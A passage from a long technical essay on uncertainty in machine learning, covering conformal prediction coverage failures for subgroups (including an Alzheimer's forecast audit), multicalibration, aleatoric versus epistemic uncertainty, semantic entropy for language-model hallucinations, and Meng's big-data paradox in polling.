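How much wider the ranges become depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the ranges about 43% wider, which a clinic might accept. If large errors are more common, as in Student's *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, the ranges more than triple. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 199 calibration cases to give a finite range at 99.5%, compared with 19 at 95%. Every patient gets the wider range, including those for whom the narrower one was already wide enough.

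Both impossibility results depend on making no assumptions while requiring coverage for everyone or for every large group. A statistician can relax either condition, for example by assuming smoothness, meaning that patients with similar measurements have similar spreads of outcomes. Data from similar patients then provide evidence about each individual, and coverage for each individual approaches the target as the data grow. With a finite sample, there is no guarantee unless the smoothness assumption is true.

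The alternative is to fix the groups beforehand. If a hospital divides its patients into men under 25, men from 25 to 35 and so on, it can run split conformal prediction separately in each group, and the counting argument applies to each one. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a margin for every large enough group that contains the patient and use the widest.

This stays practical if the collection of groups isn't too rich. Its richness is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of patients for which the collection can pick out every possible subset. If a group is everyone within some distance of a central point, and there are *d* measurements, the dimension is *d* + 1. The ranges are close to the best of their type when the dimension is well below δ*n*/(log *n*)², where *n* is the number of calibration patients and δ is the smallest group share that counts. With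 ten measurements, the dimension is 11. With 10,000 calibration patients and a minimum group share of 10%, the limit is about 12, ignoring an unspecified constant. Since 11 is not well below 12, the theory requires considerably more than 10,000 patients.

### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how often these failures occur in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They used data from 400 volunteers in the ADNI study and 658 in the OASIS-3 study. Two models used measurements from each volunteer's first visit to forecast brain and memory markers 12, 24 and 48 months later. A visit counted as covered only if every marker fell within its band.

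The audit covered nine attributes of genetic risk, severity of illness and demographics. Zhong and colleagues chose the highest-risk group for each before looking at any coverage figures, except for sex, where they chose men by convention. OASIS-3 lacked one attribute, which left 17 pairings of study and attribute. Two models and two coverage targets, 90% and 95%, brought the total to 68 combinations. In 57 of them, coverage of the high-risk group fell more than one percentage point below the target, although overall coverage was on target.

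The 57 failures probably include every combination in which at least one of the two standard methods failed. The paper's abstract attributes them all to bands calibrated on the whole population, but 57 of 68 is 84%, and the paper's later figures show that those bands under-covered 44% of the high-risk groups. Bands calibrated separately for each group under-covered 71%.

For the population-wide bands, the coverage shortfall averaged 6.1 points in groups defined by genetic risk or severity (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9) and 0.0 points in groups defined by sex, age, education or race (−1.9 to 1.7). The zero average hid shortfalls in some demographic groups, just as an average over patients can. Coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with little education, but better-covered groups canceled out these shortfalls.

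The table gives one model's results for five of the ADNI groups. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, CDR-SB is a dementia severity score, and MMSE is a test of memory and thinking on which low scores are bad.

| High-risk group | Visits | Shared band, 90% target | Shared band, 95% target | Separate bands, 95% target | Repaired bands, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
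| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| CDR-SB above 4 | 40 | 82.5% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| MMSE below 24 | 45 | 88.9% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 97.8% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

Many of these groups are tiny. The 82.5% figure is 33 visits out of 40, and luck alone could produce a shortfall of that size fairly often, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many groups, both studies and both models.

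Calculating a separate band for each group often made the problem much worse. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases in rare groups. With *n* calibration cases, the widest finite margin that split conformal prediction can set is the largest error among them, and a new case has a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1) of falling within it. Nine patients therefore give at most 90% coverage, even if the target is higher, and 95% coverage requires 19. When there are too few cases, the standard procedure returns an infinite band, which is no use to a clinician, so the audit used the largest error instead and accepted the lower coverage. Across 1,346 small groups in ADNI, actual coverage differed from *n*/(*n* + 1) by 0.2 percentage points on average.

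Shared bands fail for a different reason, which the paper calls tail-heaviness. A group's forecasts may go badly wrong more often than other people's, so a margin wide enough for 90% of the population is too narrow for 90% of the group. More data won't help, because a larger sample only estimates the same unsuitable margin more precisely. Among the groups with plenty of cases, those whose own 90% or 95% margin was wider relative to the population's tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.83. Tail-heaviness does more harm at the 90% target, where the shared band is narrower, while rarity does more harm at the 95% target, which takes more patients to reach.

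The fix has three parts. First, each group gets its own margin, which deals with the heavy tails but leaves few cases per group. Second, to get more cases, Zhong and colleagues divided the patients into ten parts and pooled the errors from the nine parts not under test, taking each patient's error from a model that had not been trained on that patient. This raised the typical number of calibration visits for a group at one time point from about 17 to about 78. Third, no group's margin may be narrower than the population's.

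With a 95% target, the shared band covered 87.5% of patients with CDR-SB above 4. A separate band for this group covered only 72.5%, but pooling errors raised its coverage to 95.0%, with a band 1.6 times as wide as the pooled shared band. Over all 17 pairings, separate bands with pooling had coverage 4.3 points higher than the shared band. However, pooling lowers the theoretical guarantee to a little under 1 − 2α, so a 95% target guarantees slightly less than 90% coverage, although coverage in practice is usually better.

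The repair had too little data for patients with overlapping risks. There were only about 12 calibration visits for patients who carried APOE4 and also had a CDR-SB score above 4, and their coverage stayed near 91%, below the 95% target. These are probably the patients for whom a doctor would most want a reliable forecast.

### Groups nobody has named

An audit like this one works because doctors already know which patients are at high risk. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, argue that the groups that matter for calibration are often unknown and may not match sex, race or any other recorded attribute. They also found, on hospital records, that methods designed to protect particular groups often listed many more possible diagnoses for each patient to do so, which makes the list less useful to the doctor. Their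 method learns a small number of recurring error patterns, describes each patient as a mixture of them, and adjusts the patient's cut-off to match. It keeps the marginal guarantee, but how much it helps a particular group depends on how well the learned patterns describe that group's errors, which is not guaranteed.

In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) propose looking for failures without a list of groups, by training a second model to predict from a patient's features whether the range will contain the true outcome. If coverage is 95% for everybody, the second model can beat a constant prediction of 95% on new cases only by luck. An improvement too large to be luck means that coverage varies, and the size of the improvement shows by how much.

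In the doctor's example, suppose that under-25s make up 5% of patients, and that the ranges always miss them but never miss anyone else. The constant prediction has a Brier score of 0.0475, while a second model that learns to use age has a score of zero. The difference, 0.0475, is the average squared gap between each person's coverage and the target. With real data, the second model is imperfect and its improvement understates how much coverage varies, so the test can reveal a failure but can't prove there is none. The test also needs cases that the second model wasn't trained on, because the model could otherwise score well by fitting noise.

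### Multicalibration

Stated probabilities have the same weakness as ranges. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) give the example of a lender and a disadvantaged community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. Suppose half the members will certainly repay and half certainly won't. If the lender gives every member a 50% chance of repaying, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but the good borrowers lose out even if their records clearly distinguish them from the rest.

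Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. If the good borrowers are one of those groups, predicting 50% for them violates this requirement. The groups may overlap and needn't be defined by sensitive attributes. The algorithm takes a tolerance α and a band width λ, and works as follows.

1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone.
2. Sort the predictions into bands of width λ. For each group and each band, collect the members of the group whose predictions lie in the band, and skip any set that is too small to matter.
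3. Compare the set's average prediction with the frequency of the outcome in the data. If they differ by more than about α, shift all the predictions in the set by the difference.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a full pass produces no corrections.
5. Replace the predictions in each band by their average.

The corrections resemble those that Roth and his co-authors use to reconcile two models, and they end for the same reason. If every group contains at least a share γ of the population, each correction lowers the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least α³λγ/16. That average starts at no more than 1/4, because the model initially predicts 50% for everyone and so is never more than 50 percentage points off. There can therefore be at most 4/(α³λγ) corrections. If α, λ and γ are all 0.1, the limit is 400,000, which is a pessimistic figure.

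In step 3, the sets depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier checks against the data, so an algorithm that keeps reusing one sample may end up fitting chance patterns in that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the information the algorithm gets from each check. It submits its current average and receives only confirmation that the figure is close enough or a slightly noisy correction. They took the technique from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individual records.

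The finished predictions are close to the observed frequencies in every group in the collection, except perhaps for a small share of each group's members. The procedure can also start from an existing model, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this raises the model's mean squared error by less than 6α. This limit is loose, since it is 0.06 when the tolerance α is one percentage point, and many useful models have Brier scores of around 0.1. They also show, more reassuringly, that when the procedure changes a model's predictions substantially, the predictions become more accurate.

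Researchers took longer to establish how much data multicalibration needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts earlier results to a single measure, the largest calibration error across the groups. By that measure, the 2017 algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ cases for an error of ε, and the best current methods need about 1/ε³. The paper proves that no method can improve on the exponent of 3 if the number of groups may grow, even slowly, as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². For an error of five percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms, the three formulas give 1.28 billion, 8,000 and 400 cases.

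With a fixed list of groups, the exponent falls back to 2, because one can sort people by exactly which groups they belong to and use the observed frequency for each combination. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own data. The measure also weights a group's error by its size. A group that makes up 1% of the population can add at most 0.01, so an overall error of 0.05 doesn't limit how wrong the model can be about that group.

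Protecting more groups requires little extra data but much more computing. Suppose a lender records 100 yes-or-no attributes and wants to protect every group defined by four of them, which makes about 63 million groups. The 2017 algorithm's bound on the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so protecting all of these groups takes about four times as much data as protecting 100. The running time grows in direct proportion to the number of groups, so it increases by a factor of about 600,000. Shortcuts exist for some well-structured collections of groups, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, no algorithm can be fast for every collection.

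The collection of groups also has to be fixed before the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds, after seeing the results, a set of people who did better than predicted. The model may have missed something about them, or they may have been lucky. The researchers therefore require the model to be calibrated only for groups that somebody could have identified from the recorded data, using a type of rule agreed in advance. If the lender never recorded what sets the good borrowers apart, no rule can identify them, and a multicalibrated model will still predict the community's average for them.

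## How do models represent what they do not know?

A lender might give everyone in a community a 50% chance of repaying because repayment there depends on luck, such as who falls ill that year. Uncertainty from randomness in the outcome is called aleatoric. More data would not remove it, so the lender can only charge for the risk. The lender might also give a 50% chance because it has made too few loans in the community to have much idea of the true rate. Uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge is called epistemic. More data or a better model could reduce it, so the lender can make a few small trial loans to learn more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* links the growing interest in this distinction to practical uses of machine learning in which safety matters.

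### One probability and its temperature

A classifier's basic statement of uncertainty is the set of probabilities it computes from its scores with the exponential formula, which engineers call the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that miscalibration had grown worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. Its favored remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every score $z_k$ by one positive number *T* before the softmax:

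$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 2 changes the earlier probabilities from 0.67 to 0.51 for cat, from 0.24 to 0.31 for dog and from 0.09 to 0.19 for rabbit. The developer picks the temperature that gives the true labels the highest probability on data held back from training. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, accuracy stays the same, because dividing all the scores by one number does not change which is largest. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes variants with more adjustable numbers, such as a separate temperature for each class.

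Adjusting a single softmax temperature can correct a model that is too confident everywhere, but not one that gives 90% confidence to both common and rare cases when it is less accurate on the rare ones. If that model chooses between two answers, any temperature changes its confidence in both kinds of case by the same amount. A softmax probability of 50% also doesn't show whether the outcome is random or the model has learned too little to predict it.

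### Several models instead of one

Training normally produces one setting of the weights, although many other settings might fit the data about as well. A Bayesian model keeps track of all of them. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting before any data arrive. It then raises the probability of settings that fit the training data well and lowers the probability of the others, and the result is the posterior, $q(\theta)$. To predict an outcome *y* from features *x*, it averages over the posterior:

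$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, q(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Suppose there are only two possible settings, equally probable at first, and the training data are four times as probable under the first as under the second. The posterior probabilities of the settings are then 80% and 20%. If a new applicant's chance of repaying is 90% under the first setting and 40% under the second, the averaged prediction is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

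A network with millions of weights has too many possible settings for engineers to calculate its uncertainty exactly, so they approximate it. The Laplace approximation finds one good setting and fits a bell curve around it. Monte Carlo dropout repeats each prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off.

An ensemble is a simpler way to represent uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed training several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and averaging their predictions. The user treats disagreement between the networks about a case as a sign of uncertainty.

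Evidential methods train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that, for a yes-or-no question, the network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution with mean α/(α + β). If both numbers are 1, every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. If both are 50, nearly all of the distribution lies between 40% and 60%. The prediction is 50% either way, but the sum α + β is meant to show how much evidence supports it, as if the network had seen that many similar cases.

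### Splitting the total in two

All these methods produce a collection of predictions for one case, and two standard formulas divide their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For a numerical forecast, suppose the model with setting θ predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a noise variance $\sigma_\theta^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{E_\theta\bigl[\sigma_\theta^2\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mu_\theta\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

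If three models forecast that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10, 12 and 14 mmHg, each with a noise variance of 4, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is 4. The epistemic part is the variance of the three forecasts, 2.67.

For a classifier, the formula uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. This is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into

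$$H\bigl(E_\theta[p_\theta]\bigr) = \underbrace{E_\theta\bigl[H(p_\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, is the total minus the members' average entropy. The table applies the formula to an ensemble answering a yes-or-no question.

| Members' probability of "yes" | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
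| All say 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half say 1%, half say 99% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All say 99%, and the answer is "no" | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The split is useful when the average prediction is 50%. If every member predicts 50%, they all treat the outcome as a toss-up. If half predict 1% and half predict 99%, each prediction is close to certain but at least half are badly wrong, so more data should help.

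Not all researchers accept this reading of the divided ensemble. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one giving a probability of 0 and the other 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the models, but other researchers define it by the number of models that are still plausible, which makes it close to zero because only two remain. A third definition uses distance from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

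An ensemble's size also limits how much its members can disagree. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) shows that this disagreement, measured in bits, cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of members. Five members can therefore express at most 2.3 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even with 1,000 possible labels, when total uncertainty could reach about 10 bits.

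The most worrying case is the bottom row of the table, where every member makes the same mistake with 99% confidence and the formula gives almost no uncertainty of either kind. The formula uses only the members' predictions, so it can't detect an error they all share.

### How a shared mistake becomes noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that this is a general weakness of the standard methods. They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

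- Approximation error arises when the chosen type of model can't express the true relationship, as with a straight line drawn through curved data.
- Estimation bias arises when the model could express the relationship, but limited data and training methods that favor simple solutions pull it away from the truth.
- Data uncertainty exists because a different sample of training cases would have produced a different model.
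- Procedural uncertainty exists because a different random start would have produced a different model from the same sample.
- Distributional uncertainty arises when the cases in use differ from the training cases.

The members of a standard ensemble differ only in their random starts, so their disagreement measures procedural uncertainty and leaves out the rest.

To test this, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a known curve with known noise:

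$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise variance} = x^4$$

Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with hardly any noise, and fewer than a fifth of the training points fall there. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. A good method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high aleatoric uncertainty above it.

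The ensemble did badly on the left. Its members failed to follow the waves, reported a lot of noise where there was almost none, and agreed with one another, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. The reason lies in how such networks learn. Each one outputs a prediction $\hat f$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and training minimizes the average of

$$\frac{(y-\hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\log \hat\sigma^2}{2}$$

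A network that can't reduce its misses can still lower the first term by reporting more noise, and the second term stops it from reporting too much. The best compromise is a variance equal to the average squared miss, which includes the network's own error as well as the true noise:

$$E[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2$$

At *x* = 0.1 the true noise variance is 0.0001. If the networks miss the curve by 0.5, they learn a variance of 0.2501, so a user would conclude that the outcome there is unpredictable even though a better model could predict it almost exactly.

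Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks from ten random starts on each of 20 fresh datasets and measured how much the predictions varied. With 100 training points, this variance averaged 0.041, but a ten-member ensemble's estimate was only 0.007. Training each member on a different resampling of the data did no better, giving 0.006. The first ensemble's average bias was 0.147. Squaring it to match the scale of a variance gives 0.022, about three times that ensemble's epistemic estimate.

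Some Bayesian methods instead overestimated epistemic uncertainty. The Laplace approximation reported a variance of 4.2, about a hundred times too high. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the data. They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but that advice doesn't fit these overestimates.

*JUCAL* (2026) argues that the confusion between bias and noise disappears with a sufficiently expressive model. This solves the problem of approximation error, since a flexible enough network can represent almost any curve, but not the problem of estimation bias. The networks in the test had four hidden layers of 100 units each, and they struggled with the waves because the data was sparse and training favored smooth solutions. Anyone who trains on limited data has to accept some bias of this kind.

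### Do the two estimates measure different things?

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts also fails if the two estimates rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. Rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

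Some correlation is expected because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for 0.45 at most. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a score that measures how far a photograph's features lie from those of the training photographs. Separate measurements therefore seem possible with separate tools. However, the distance score had an advantage in their test of epistemic uncertainty because its developers had tuned it on the same kind of image corruption, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was more severe.

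To test whether a method separates aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) from epistemic uncertainty (what the model has not learned), researchers must check that each estimate tracks its own kind and does not respond to the other. The first check alone can miss what *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes as a "total uncertainty trap", in which a method reports the sum of both kinds under both names. Each estimate then tends to rise with the kind it is supposed to measure, although the method has separated nothing. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), ensembles came closest to passing both checks, but no current method passed fully. In one comparison from that paper, the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 in a network adapted from an already trained one and 0.312 in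 a network trained from scratch. This matters because developers now usually start from a trained network.

Newer evidence is less discouraging. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the measurements from 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes for them using random functions with known noise. This let them calculate how uncertain a learner with the right assumptions should be after seeing the training data. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic.

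Wizgall and colleagues defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that still fit the data, together with the gap between the model's prediction and the center of that spread. Every method tracked the spread better than the two combined, which supports the complaint that the estimates leave out bias. But the true spread and the true noise were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average. An ensemble's estimates of epistemic uncertainty and noise had a correlation of only 0.36, so by this measure the ensemble didn't mix the two at all. The result covers only numerical forecasts, so it doesn't overturn what Mucsányi and colleagues found for photographs.

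Another approach is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trained one part of a model to predict the model's errors and another to predict how much human labelers disagree. The correlation between the two estimates fell substantially on five benchmarks. The method requires several people to label the same cases. In the related *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement only in datasets that recorded it.

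Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the trouble starts with the concepts, because researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two distinct quantities. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. The uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has only that question to go on, but reducible if it can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues still defend the two terms as a quick way to say what a method is for, and as useful in choosing which new training examples to collect, provided that researchers define them each time.

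### The dispute over evidential methods

Evidential methods have the added difficulty of learning a distribution over probabilities from data that contain only outcomes. Jürgens and colleagues analyzed the two usual ways of training an evidential network.

One way to score a predicted distribution over probabilities is to use only its mean. A flat Beta distribution, with α and β both equal to 1, gets the same score as one with both equal to 50, so the data can't determine the spread. The other way is to average the loss over every probability in the distribution. For an event with a true chance of 50%, a distribution concentrated at 50% has a log loss of 0.69, and the flat one has a loss of 1.00. Spread always increases the average loss, so training pushes it towards zero however few cases the network has seen.

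Developers therefore add a penalty for distributions that are too narrow. Jürgens and colleagues proved that this penalty works like a fixed "uncertainty budget" for the training cases, whose size depends on a number the developer chose. In a simulation, they compared evidential networks with the real variation among ordinary networks trained on 100 fresh samples. When they averaged the loss without a penalty, the reported ranges shrank almost to a line. With a penalty, the ranges were wider but still wrong, especially where there were no data. By definition, epistemic uncertainty should vanish with infinite data, but Shen, Ryu and colleagues report in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that the epistemic uncertainty from these methods does not.

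The main reply is that many tasks need only a ranking. A hospital that can have a radiologist recheck 100 X-rays a day needs to know which 100 are the least certain, not how uncertain each one is. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and suggest that it explains why evidential methods often get good results. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found two evidential methods considerably better than the others at giving wrong answers more uncertainty than right ones. In the tests by Wizgall and colleagues, however, an evidential method was one of the two worst, so the ranking isn't dependable either. Even with a perfect ranking, the hospital wouldn't know how many of the remaining X-rays to expect errors on.

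### Language models and the spread of meanings

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. But "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" all mean the same thing, so each wording may have a low probability even when the total for all answers that mean Paris is high.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is often a better signal than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. Stated confidence can still be too high, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that it exceeded accuracy in every model tested.

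In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Use another model to check whether each pair of answers imply each other, and group the answers that do.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

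Suppose five answers about the capital of Australia are all worded differently, but three mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. The entropy of the wordings is 2.32 bits, while the entropy of the meanings, called semantic entropy, is 0.97 bits. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence in the original tests.

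*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that a small model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper concludes that the model's uncertainty was low for its tokens but high for its answer. However, the two figures can't describe the same distribution, because if "D" had a probability above 99.9%, the chance of getting three other letters in five samples would be about one in a hundred million. The samples presumably came from different settings, such as a higher temperature, so the example mainly shows that the measured uncertainty depends on how one samples.

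Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. A mistake that the model repeats every time belongs in the bottom row of the table. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones in only 58% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. *HACK* (2025) also found wrong answers with low semantic entropy, and more of them when the sampling was less random.

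Even when a model answers wrongly, its probabilities sometimes contain evidence of the right answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), nine models gave the correct concept a probability of at least 20% in 16% to 47% of their wrong answers. Low entropy is also ambiguous because, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes, a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. A filter based on entropy alone therefore can't distinguish the two.

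### Credal sets and joint distributions

Averaging an ensemble's predictions discards information about which members disagreed and by how much. A credal set keeps this information by treating every weighted mixture of the members' predictions as a plausible distribution. Each answer has a lower and an upper probability, which are the smallest and largest that any member gives it. Manchingal and colleagues built such sets from several fine-tuned versions of one language model. Their system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that have not been ruled out.

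If the versions put Paris at 55 to 80% and Lyon at 10 to 30%, the system answers Paris because the ranges don't overlap. If the ranges do overlap, as with 40 to 80% and 15 to 45%, it returns both. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a single answer 73 to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the test, and 89 to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the supporting text, it gave a single answer to 65–71% of questions, down from 87–92%.

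A credal set distinguishes the first two rows of the table, since members that all give 50% produce a single value and divided members produce a range from 1 to 99%. It does not reveal a mistake that all the members share. If they all assign 99% to the same wrong answer, the range has no width and the system returns that answer. Adding members can widen the ranges but never narrow them, so the number of answers returned also depends on how many versions the developer trained.

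Aldomà and colleagues propose modelling how likely the input itself is, along with the answer:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

A confident prediction on an unfamiliar input would then get a low joint probability. In their test on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, ranking cases by joint probability worked better than ranking them by the prediction alone. But they used the true probability of each input, which nobody has in practice, and they acknowledge that models of complex inputs such as photographs are often poor. Users also can't tell from a low joint probability alone whether it comes from a strange input, a noisy outcome or a lack of knowledge.

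It also wouldn't expose a shared mistake about a familiar kind of case, where both the input and the wrong answer get a high probability. For this kind of bias, Jiménez and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't rely on the model's own uncertainty, either by comparing its predictions with outcomes that weren't used to train it or by asking people who know the subject.

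## What if the training data do not represent the cases a model meets?

Users can learn what to expect from a model by checking it against new outcomes only if the new cases resemble those it will be used on. Data are representative when a case's chance of being included is unrelated to its outcome. Most large datasets don't meet this standard. Hospital records, for example, cover only people who went to hospital, and online surveys cover only people who chose to answer. For simple averages, an exact formula shows how far having millions of records makes up for these gaps.

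### The error of an average

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts with a population of *N* people, of whom a dataset includes *n*. Let *Y* be the outcome, such as 1 for a Trump voter and 0 for anybody else, and let *R* be 1 if the dataset includes a person and 0 if it doesn't. The dataset's average is the population average of *R* × *Y* divided by the population average of *R*, which is the share included, *f* = *n*/*N*. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so

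$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between inclusion in the data and the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data arose, as long as the recorded values are correct.

A random sample keeps the correlation ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√*N*, which is about 0.00007 for the roughly 230 million eligible US voters in 2016. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps the correlation that small.

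The formula also shows how large a random sample would be equally accurate. The squared error of a random sample of *m* people averages about σ²/*m*, if *m* is a small part of the population. Setting this equal to the square of the formula above gives the effective sample size:

$$m \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng applied this to the 2016 presidential election. He roughly guessed that all the polls late in the campaign together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 from the CCES, a large online election survey whose raw answers understated Trump's share in every state. The effective sample size is then 0.01/0.99 × 1/0.000025, or about 400, which is 99.98% smaller than the combined sample.

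In an evenly divided electorate, a correlation as small as 0.005 means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer the polls and 1.05% of everyone else does. Trump then polls at 47.5% instead of 50%. That 2.5-point error is the same size as the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. The example is an illustration, because Meng took the correlation from one survey's unadjusted answers, and pollsters adjust theirs.

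The usual margin of error for a poll is at most 1/√*n*, which for 2.3 million people is 0.07 points. The actual error in this example is nearly 40 times as large. If ten times as many people answered in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 47.5%, but the margin would shrink to 0.02 points. Ordinary error bars measure only random sampling error, which averages out as the sample grows, while the error from differences in people's willingness to answer remains. Meng calls this the big data paradox because more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

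The state results fit this account. A more populous state usually supplies more respondents, so its interval is narrower, but its estimate is about as far off as those for other states. The errors in the CCES estimates of Trump's share, measured in standard errors, grew with the number of voters in the state, and the intervals contained the true result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont. The estimates of Clinton's share showed no such trend.

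Calculating ρ requires a count of the whole population from another source, because the dataset has no information about the people it leaves out. Such counts are rare, but the Covid vaccination campaigns produced one.

### Vaccination surveys

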